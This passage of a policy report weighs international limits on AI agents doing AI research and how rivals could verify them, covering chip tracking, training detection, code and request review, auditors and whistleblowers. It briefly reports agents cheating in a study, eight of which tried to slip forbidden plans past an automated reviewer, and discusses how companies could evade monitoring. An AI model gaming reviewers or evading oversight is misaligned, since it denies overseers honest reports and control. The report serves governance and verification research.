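A more precise rule would cover practice tasks instead of code. frmsaul notes that some data companies specifically sell tasks that train models to improve AI. Beren's argument about uneven AI progress suggests that a developer could stop buying these tasks with little harm to ordinary programmers. The rule would help only if models don't gain skill at AI research as they gain general skill. The results in political economy suggest that they might, since the ability to design a good study seems to carry over between fields. Even so, banning these tasks would probably delay automated AI research a little, and it is the only one of these training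 rules that would have small side effects.

### Restricting users or purposes

If the model can't be made safe to sell without restrictions, a rule could limit who uses it, perhaps by requiring providers to refuse research-capable agents to unlicensed AI developers. The group to watch is fairly small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research.

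The most important users of coding agents are the companies that make the models, and they don't need to buy access. They use agents for ordinary work as well as AI research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors (faults in the interface through which programs exchange requests) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. A ban on coding agents at AI companies would have prevented those fixes, and an exception for such work would make the rule depend on what the agents are used for.

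IFP sorts work by its purpose when it proposes moving chips and staff from risky internal research to customers, new applications and safety. This is easy at the extremes, such as a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and an agent that looks for a better way to train its successor, but much of the work in between serves both ends. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, mentions that OpenAI's Sol model cut the company's cost of serving its models by 20%. That is good for customers and counts as deployment, but it also frees a fifth of the chips behind the same service, which the company can give to research.

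Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list everything that AI research involves. It divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. The list would help negotiators argue about particular tasks instead of "research" in general. But it overlaps with ordinary commercial software work, since one group of tasks is keeping the service to customers stable, which any large website has to do.

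Safety research is even harder to classify. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues raised scores for honesty and resistance to misuse. The same software could use different scores to search for ways to make a model better at mathematics or hacking. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This experiment would qualify for support under a treaty that encouraged safety work, but a ban on AI building its successors might forbid it.

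Supporters of a purpose rule can point out that laws often depend on intentions, and that an agent's intentions are easier to infer than a person's because it needs instructions and leaves a record of what it did. Chen and colleagues checked the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39. In eight of those, the agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer, and none of the eight reached the top three on the study's leaderboard. This is encouraging, but the agents were not trying very hard to hide, and the people running the study wanted to catch them. A company that wanted to break the rule would write misleading instructions itself, and a rival would need some way to monitor what that company's agents were really computing.

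### Restricting scale or internal use

A limit on scale would avoid questions about intent by exempting small projects, but a lot of useful AI research is small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 FLOP, to come up with around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The automated safety researchers needed less compute, since 150 half-hour attempts at one fault would take about 75 hours of training on a single chip. A threshold low enough to cover such projects would also cover universities and many ordinary businesses.

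A scale limit is a useful check on the last step of research. Many ideas that look good in a small model fail in a large one, so a developer eventually has to test them with an amount of computing that inspectors could find. But a narrow limit would still allow people to run large experiments, so inspectors would also have to find out whether agents had designed a given experiment.

The remaining possibility is to separate internal from external use. Customers could use a coding agent however they liked, but the developer could not use it to work on its own models. This would apply the restriction where the danger is greatest, because outsiders don't have a frontier company's training code, unreleased models or largest clusters. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them.

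A badly written rule could backfire. If it let companies use only released models internally, they would have a reason to release a dangerous model early. They could also move the research to a subsidiary or a friendly start-up, which would then count as a customer. A customer might also be a rival AI developer with its own large computing clusters. The rule would therefore have to cover anyone using agents to improve a frontier model, whoever owned the agents.

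With that change, internal use seems the most workable place to draw the line, especially in combination with scale. The rule would limit how much computing power agents may use to work on the training methods of frontier models, and it would apply only to the few companies with enough chips to matter. Ordinary customers would hardly notice it. Small projects would escape the rule, and inspectors would still face disputes over work with two purposes, but only at a handful of known organisations, where they could question the staff and read the logs.

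### Models that anyone can download

Rules for users, purposes and internal use assume that some company controls the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't refuse a customer, read the logs or withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can train it further. Chen and colleagues changed the behaviour of small downloadable models with half an hour of training on one chip. Their changes made the models safer, but the method isn't limited to safety improvements.

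Restricting open-weight models would meet strong opposition. Willison describes a July 2026 open letter defending them, signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The letter argues that outsiders can study open models and find their weaknesses, while a few closed models would be single points of failure that thieves could still breach. It also defends distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

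Distillation matters for a narrow limit because it could transfer research skill from a closed model to an open one. A treaty might allow a company to sell a capable agent on condition that the company monitored its use for forbidden research. A customer could then train an open model on the agent's answers and use that model to do the forbidden research without being monitored. Providers would have to look for customers who were copying the model as well as those using it for AI research.

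Open models still need chips to run. A laboratory with eight H100s can try out new methods with a downloaded agent, but it can't run thousands of copies or test its ideas at the scale of a frontier model. Open weights therefore weaken controls on models much more than controls on computing. They would let AI research continue slowly in many places, but would not on their own make a very fast feedback loop possible there.

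The better open models are, the more serious the leak becomes. If the trend on *TasteVal* continued, an open model six months behind the leaders would have about a quarter of their computing advantage, which today would make it a little over half as efficient as the human experts. Six months later, open models would match Claude Opus 5.5, and researchers who downloaded one would keep it for good. To keep research-capable models from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict their release before they reached the threshold for limiting their use.

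## How rivals could check that the limit is being kept

A rule about how AI companies use their own agents could reassure a rival country only if somebody from outside could check it. People who discuss such checks often draw on the example of nuclear weapons, where verification (the methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping an agreement) takes two main forms. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks within a country that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms-control inspectors check that one state is keeping its agreement with another, under rules the two have negotiated. Checking a limit on automated AI research would combine the hard parts of both, because inspectors would have to look for diverted computing power inside ordinary businesses on behalf of a rival country.

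In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate declared computing from undeclared computing. Inspectors have to confirm that a country describes its declared computing truthfully and that the rules allow it. They also have to confirm that known data centres did no undeclared computing, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. A full version of each layer could in principle be enough by itself, so the agreement could survive the failure of one.

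| Layer | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Traces of what each chip has done | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
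| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, and contradictions between them | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Baker and colleagues were considering projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which covers frontier training runs but not most research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 catalogue by Aaron Scher, co-author of the MIRI draft agreement, lists 28 measures for checking limits on research itself. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for organisations that declare themselves, 5 for checking declared chips, and 3 for preventing the development or spread of research-capable models and methods. Scher was writing about a general halt,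 under which any unapproved experiment on frontier methods is a violation. Under a limit on automated research, an inspector who found such an experiment would still have to find out whether a person or an AI designed it.

### Locating the chips

Inspectors need to know where chips are before they can inspect them. The simplest method is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start doing this immediately if they let each other's inspectors in. The inspectors would not need to see any code or data.

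Rivals could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers at known places. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that comes back within two milliseconds shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The owner would reveal only a rough location and wouldn't have to let foreigners into the building. But the method depends on the key staying secret, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

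Both methods work better if inspectors can follow chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues would look for them with supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and data on power consumption. They think these older chips will still matter as new production shrinks their share of the total. A secret project can do as much with 50,000 unrecorded chips when they are 1% of the world's supply as when they were 10%.

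### Telling training from inference

Rivals would also need to check whether the chips are being used for training or inference. In training, many chips each process part of the data, then exchange updates before the next step. A training run therefore uses power in a regular rhythm and sends a lot of data between chips, while inference mostly consists of separate requests.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of training in a data centre's power use, but relies on simulated data because real measurements were lacking. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws during training, inference and work unrelated to AI, including cases in which the declaration was false. Metering the current doesn't involve reading the model or the data. But the measurements cover only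 one chip, and a government would want to see the method work in a data centre where tens of thousands of chips do many jobs at once before relying on it.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest making large training runs impractical, so that inspectors don't have to detect them. A data centre would connect its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. A chatbot's answer of a thousand tokens is a few kilobytes, whereas a full set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B is about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. The slow links could therefore carry answers but would be too slow for the groups to train a model together efficiently. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code, and the existing technology would need only minor changes.

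A fuller check is to account for all the computing. The owner keeps a register of every job, and inspectors confirm enough of it to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. To test an entry, they can rerun part of the job and compare the results in a small data centre that both sides trust, and only the verdict has to leave it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to keep a site's owner from later changing their account of what it ran. The inspectors' equipment captures all traffic in and out of the site and records the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the data that would change if the data were altered. If inspectors later ask about a job, the owner has to show that it matches the recorded traffic. A match would show that the site ran what the owner declared and nothing more, but not that the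 agreement allowed it.

Cryptographic proofs might eventually make the repeated run unnecessary. They can show that a computer carried out a particular calculation without revealing the private data that went into it, but they take a lot of computation to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures how much they take for inference, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, and lists seven open problems that must be solved to make the proofs practical.

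Engineers could also put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. As of August 2026, however, IFP considered no AI verification technology mature.

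### Checking what the work is for

Inspectors could enforce a cap on training runs by distinguishing training from inference, but that wouldn't be enough to enforce a limit on automated research. Research agents run on inference, as customer service chatbots do, so inspectors would need to know something about what the computation is being used for.

One way to check is to look for the results of forbidden research. Developers would submit the code for large training runs, and an automated reviewer would compare its methods with those already known. The reviewer could report only that the code contains a new training method, without showing anyone the code. An unknown method would be evidence of a violation under a general halt, but under a narrow limit it would only be a reason to ask questions, because people could still invent methods legally. The developer would then have to show where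 the method came from, using research plans registered in advance, records of experiments and the logs of any agents involved. American ethics boards and drug regulators already review research plans before studies on people begin, though more slowly than an AI company would tolerate.

Inspectors could instead have software scan the prompts, answers and tool use of people and agents working with models, and send anything that looks like forbidden research to a human. Of all the checks on declared computing, this one most directly examines the conduct that a limit on automated research would forbid. AI companies already run similar filters against misuse, and Scher's catalogue rates the difficulty of adding AI research to them as small. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the filter covers every chip and every request. The filter would also need a rule for work with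 two purposes, such as cutting the cost of serving a model, and it would scan a great many private conversations unrelated to AI research.

IFP mentions a more private version, in which a trusted AI system inspects a company's sensitive material, reports only whether the agreement was breached, and then wipes its memory. The idea is attractive, but each government would have to believe that the other had not influenced the inspector's training. The inspector would also have to judge research well, which is still one of current models' weaker skills.

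Under an approved-model list, monitored chips would run only the models on the list. Inspectors would check only which model a chip was running, not what anyone used it for. An approved list is safer than a list of banned models because nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability. But an approved list works poorly for a limit meant to restrain only superintelligence and automated AI research. Customers pay for coding agents that can do much of the work of AI research, so excluding research-capable models would also exclude the best coding tools.

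The methods differ a good deal in how ready they are.

| Method | Closest precedent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Intelligence agencies track nuclear material in support of the IAEA | Usable now, with access |
| Telling training from inference | Cloud providers detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | Early tests |
| Reviewing code automatically | Commercial tools scan code for bugs and security holes | The tools exist, but inspectors can't yet be sure that every review takes place |
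| Reviewing requests to models | AI companies filter for misuse | The filters exist, but proof of full coverage does not |
| Approved-model lists | Digital rights management for films and software, which has a poor record | Needs research |
| Resident auditors | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978 | Usable now, with access |

### Auditors and records

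Resident auditors would work full time inside the few organisations most able to do forbidden research. They could read documents, question staff and ask why a cluster was busy all weekend. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 were a small version of this. The main weakness was that Anthropic chose what to redact. A treaty inspector would need to see everything relevant but tell the rival government very little. Companies would presumably allow this access more readily if both governments had approved the inspectors.

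Auditors would have less to do if companies kept good records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on research inputs needs such reports, including rules that don't mention computing, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody was effectively monitoring.

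In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a detailed scheme in which each company would log every job with its chip-hours, type, and information such as the model and the user. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing that goes to capability research from 66% to 20%, and customers get 51%. They concede that the basic version could not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

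If a company could misreport 6% of its total computing, one with a million chips could misreport the work of 60,000 of them. Auditors could still see whether capability research had fallen from 66% to about 20%, but they could not rule out substantial automated research on those 60,000 chips. The reports are therefore better for checking a cap on all research computing than a limit on research by agents.

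Scher lists several cheaper measures. Five or more employees from different divisions could periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way, much as American law makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts. This would do little against a competent violator, but it would give more people something to lose. Inspectors could also test a company's new models. If a model was much better than the company's declared research could explain, they would have a reason to investigate, but not proof of a breach.

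### Why research is harder to see than a large training run

Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding them, but new methods often start out in much smaller experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and used the original papers to estimate how much computing went into each. By these estimates, eight H100s were enough for about half of them. A cap on total operations, set at the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have allowed about half.

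Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 running at half its top speed could repeat them in less than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a full model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

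Inspectors could account for almost all of a data centre's computing and still miss secret research. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors cannot account for 200,000 of them, or less than 3%, the missing hours amount to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of top speed. That is less than a thousandth of the computing behind Grok 4, so the inspectors could rule out a secret frontier training run. But it is nearly 300 times the 10^21 FLOP that were enough for about half of Barnett's innovations, so they could rule out very little secret research. Slow links between groups of 128 chips have the same limitation, since each group has 16 times the hardware that half of the innovations required.

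Barnett's estimates probably make research look somewhat easier than it is. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier work an idea built on, and the unpublished innovations of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also often leave out the larger tests of whether an idea still worked in a big model.

Inspectors have their best chance with these larger tests, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale. A group that wanted to confirm an idea, or to build a frontier model with it, would need a cluster large enough for inspectors to know about. Scher therefore considers reviewing training code especially valuable. Review can make it hard for a small secret group to use an idea on the world's largest clusters, though it can't stop the group from having the idea.

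Research may also be getting easier to detect. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computing, the number of operations involved grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, far above the 16 that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites. But the researchers behind these innovations had little reason to economise because they had plenty of chips. Barnett expects that under a strict cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and look for improvements that need less computing. Negotiators would therefore be unwise to count on the trend.

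### Undeclared projects

Checks on declared chips can't reveal an undeclared laboratory, so governments would depend mostly on people to find one. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects, and neither needs new technology.

Money can encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, secure channels, and asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to interview staff at chemical plants. An official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher with something to report might then say less. Lie detectors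 would add little at present because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA requires them for all its staff.

Inspectors need a way to enter buildings that come under suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power, so nobody knows how well it would work between rivals with something serious to hide. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of AI sites. This would discourage frivolous demands, but it might also delay inspections.

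Intelligence agencies would do much of the checking. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other with its own means, such as satellites, and forbade interference with that monitoring. IFP wants American agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of computing power, using satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip trade. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only data centres and chips leave a notable physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. Scher describes a cluster of eight H100 chips as "small enough to be effectively undetectable".

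For now, a secret project is easier to detect because it needs scarce experts as well as chips, and any of those experts might talk. If each member of staff had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reported it that year would be about 87% with 200 staff and just under 10% with ten. Real projects would choose loyal people, so the true figures would be lower, but a larger staff would still make a report more likely.

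Once AI can do the research, a secret project may need little besides computing power. There would be fewer people to interview, recruit as sources or tempt with a reward, and three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification depend partly or wholly on people. However, Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring human researchers. But inspectors can monitor AI systems only on chips they know about. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the most difficult problem, and that they become more serious if AI is already good at research before an agreement begins. The limit would therefore be easier to check if it were adopted while research still needed people.

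A narrow limit would also give inspectors less help than a general ban. Scher informally guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the worldwide effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. If only automating the research were illegal, the experts, companies and investment would remain, so an agency that noticed a group of AI researchers with a rented computing cluster would usually have found a legal business.

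### What engineers are building

The field of technical verification is very small for the job it might have to do. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by optimistic measures.

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium led by CAISI and industry. It would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, pay technical teams, and give them hardware to experiment on. The price of hardware is a serious obstacle, since a modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also offer prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as using power readings to work out what a chip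 is doing.

IFP's most useful suggestion is a competition in which teams try to cheat. Each team would get a small cluster, sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it, and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team broke one. Most published methods have never been tested against an opponent with money and a reason to win. A method that worked in the competition would deserve much more trust than one that had worked only in a laboratory, though national intelligence services have resources that no contestant would.

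The consortium's largest project would be a fully verifiable data centre, to show that the separate devices work together on frontier models at an acceptable cost. IFP expects this to take several pilot projects. Project Vela, a US military research programme that developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban, is a precedent. Chinese and Western researchers are also working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification through oversight, proof and computing infrastructure, and calls for research and testing that both countries can trust.

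If two governments wanted a limit before the verification devices were ready, they would have to rely on intelligence agencies and inspectors with very wide access, or shut data centres down. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could end up meaning pausing it. A narrow limit depends more on these devices than a general pause does, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off far more easily than they can confirm that its chips are doing only permitted work.

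### What the checks would expose

Companies and governments have good reasons to fear inspectors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the access which reassures one side can also show it valuable secrets, and that better analysis increases both the reassurance and the exposure. Software that extracts more information from a power reading is more likely to detect a violation, but it might also reveal how efficiently the rival trains its models. If the parties restrict the readings to prevent this, they are less certain that the limit is being kept, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

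Baker and colleagues suggest some protections, such as limiting monitoring to large-scale computing, vetting the measuring devices thoroughly, and requiring several parties to approve any use of a device that can also shut chips down. The first matters most to ordinary users, but it conflicts with the evidence on small experiments. The closer monitoring came to detecting research on eight chips, the more universities, businesses and private people it would cover.

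A government could also turn the system against its own citizens. Scher warns of political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. The risk is small for whistleblower schemes and large for software that monitors everything a researcher does at work. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. That may persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it is a weaker defence of a limit that leaves most AI development free, because human researchers could still reach superintelligence more slowly while citizens lived under surveillance.

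Governments will have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, whatever devices they use to check compliance. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the two sides had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required intrusive inspections. Negotiators on AI might similarly begin with large training runs, which they can check, and leave small-scale automated research for later.

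## How much of AI's value lies below the limit

Governments would accept inspections more readily if the limit itself deprived them of little of AI's value. How much they would lose depends on where that value comes from. Businesses and households can make better use of existing models, and a narrow limit should not affect this. Developers can also improve those models or build specialised ones without crossing the limit, though how much the limit restricts such work depends on how negotiators draw the line. Other benefits may come only from superintelligence or fully automated AI research, and the limit would delay or prevent these.

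### Spreading the models that exist

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from just over 800 million in October 2025. Revenue has grown much faster. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate the company sells about $68 billion a year, less than a quarter of one percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. But revenue understates the benefit. A customer who would have paid $200 for a $20 subscription gains $180 in value that revenue doesn't include.

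AI's effect on the wider economy is harder to find. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes part of that strength to companies building AI infrastructure. National accounts count a data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not it proves useful. Fast growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made other industries more productive.

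The economists Jones and Tonetti explain such gaps by "weak links", slow tasks that limit total output, as in Amdahl's law. A law firm whose software drafts contracts in minutes still has to wait for clients to reply and courts to hear cases. In Jones and Tonetti's model, calibrated on the history of automation, faster automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060.

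In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society feels the effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit them.

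Slowing frontier AI would delay its benefits except where good ideas are already waiting to be tested. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. An AI system that found the molecule instantly would get the drug to patients after eight years instead of twelve. If a limit delayed that system by three years, patients would get the drug three years later than they could have, however slow the trials were. The delay would be harmless only if trial sites were so full that the drug would have waited those three years anyway.

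Ordinary office work probably does have such a queue. More than a billion people can use today's models, yet productivity figures have barely changed, and a firm that hasn't worked out what to do with this year's model loses little if next year's comes late. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against accepting slow institutions as a given. They ask whether drug testing itself could be faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. A government that agreed to a limit could recover some of the lost benefits through reforms of this kind, which don't require better AI.

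### Ordinary work or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will be worth most as a substitute for ordinary labour. Their main evidence is the sources of past growth in American output per hour, which rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Public research may have added as much again, which would bring research's share to about a fifth. Around half of the growth came from more equipment and buildings per worker. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so most of the paid work for an AI that could do any job would be outside research.

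A fifth is probably too low an estimate of research's share of growth. Companies buy new machines partly because somebody has invented better ones, so some of the growth credited to equipment began with research. In the standard growth model, with Epoch AI's weight of 0.6 on labour, research's contribution rises from 0.4 points to about 0.67 once companies have made the extra investments. That is about 35% of growth, which still leaves most of it to other causes.

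Past growth may be a poor guide to what happens when AI does research at great speed. Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of chips for experiments to end any such acceleration early, which is plausible but far from certain.

If they are right about where AI's value comes from, a limit on using AI for AI research would give up little of it, because AI could still be used in accounting, sales, driving and nursing. But they also think that any system able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. Banning such systems would therefore also prevent the general-purpose AI worker from which they expect most of the gains. Their argument strongly supports limiting what companies do with capable models, but it also weighs strongly against banning the models themselves.

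They expected the full automation of research to come late, after AI had taken over many more routine jobs. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and following safety procedures with toxic materials. AI research doesn't require this kind of lab work, and by April 2026 agents at Anthropic were designing and running their own experiments. The forecast still looks reasonable for medicine, but AI research now seems likely to be one of the first kinds of research that AI takes over.

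### Specialised systems

Some of the clearest benefits come from systems that do one thing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. It can't write code or plan a machine learning experiment, so it falls below every limit on automated AI research or superintelligence. IFP names AlphaFold as the kind of application companies could move chips and staff to if their own automated research became too dangerous.

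Driverless cars are another example of a benefit that would not require a model that can do AI research. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars replaced all human drivers and cut deaths by 41%, half the reduction in injury crashes, they would save about 16,000 lives a year.

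But expanding driverless car services would require a lot of permission and trust. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Better perception and planning would help with such failures, and a narrow limit would allow both. But the number of lives saved over the next few years will also depend on regulators, vehicle production and how often the cars do something alarming.

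Specialised systems can depend on the same ideas as general AI. AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and Google researchers had introduced the transformer to translate languages. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft agreement could prevent the discovery of another idea that is useful for both. A limit only on research by AI agents would still allow people to look for such ideas.

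### The proofs of 2026 as a test of the limit

The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the claim that specialised systems could supply most of AI's scientific benefits, because they came from general models, including several that their developers had not released.

In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work by one agent. A month later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The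 model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

In theoretical computer science, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. This was the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially long in the worst case. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer hold. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

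Each proposed limit would have treated these systems differently.

| Proposed limit | Could a company build such a system? | Could people use it for mathematics? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes, if it is still worse than people at much other work | Yes |
| MIRI's limits on computing | Almost certainly not | Yes, if it already existed |
| Ban on companies making models that can automate AI research | Probably not | Only through an international project |
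| Limit on using agents for AI research | Yes, though later if agents had helped to build it | Yes, unless the result would improve AI training |

The first row depends on judgment. A system can far surpass most mathematicians and still fail at ordinary office work, as the best public models did when Epoch AI's Hong graded them by hand. Nobody outside the companies has tested the unreleased models in the same way. The second row is more certain because leading models had exceeded MIRI's threshold many times over by mid-2025, although OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train its mathematical model.

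The last row would preserve most of the value, because proving a theorem about fluids is not AI research. There would be disputes over borderline topics. An algorithm for 3-SAT is a result about logic, but the same agents could look for a faster way to multiply matrices, and matrix multiplication is most of what a chip does when it trains a model. Negotiators could require permission for research on a short list of such topics without restricting the rest of mathematics.

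A limit on use could still have delayed the proofs. The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. If that had been true for the whole year to October 2026, the same progress without AI's contribution would have taken about 20 months instead of 12, and Anthropic's refutation might have come in mid-2027. This assumes a limit strict enough to cover agents working with people. An eight-month wait seems tolerable for questions that had been open for decades, but less so for a cancer drug.

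Medicine is unlikely to move as fast as mathematics, even once models are good enough. A computer can verify a formal proof in a way it can't verify a drug's safety, and a mathematician can use the theorem the same day. The proofs show how much a general model can add when its answer can be checked and nothing physical has to happen afterwards, but few of the benefits politicians hope for meet both conditions.

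### What investors have already paid for

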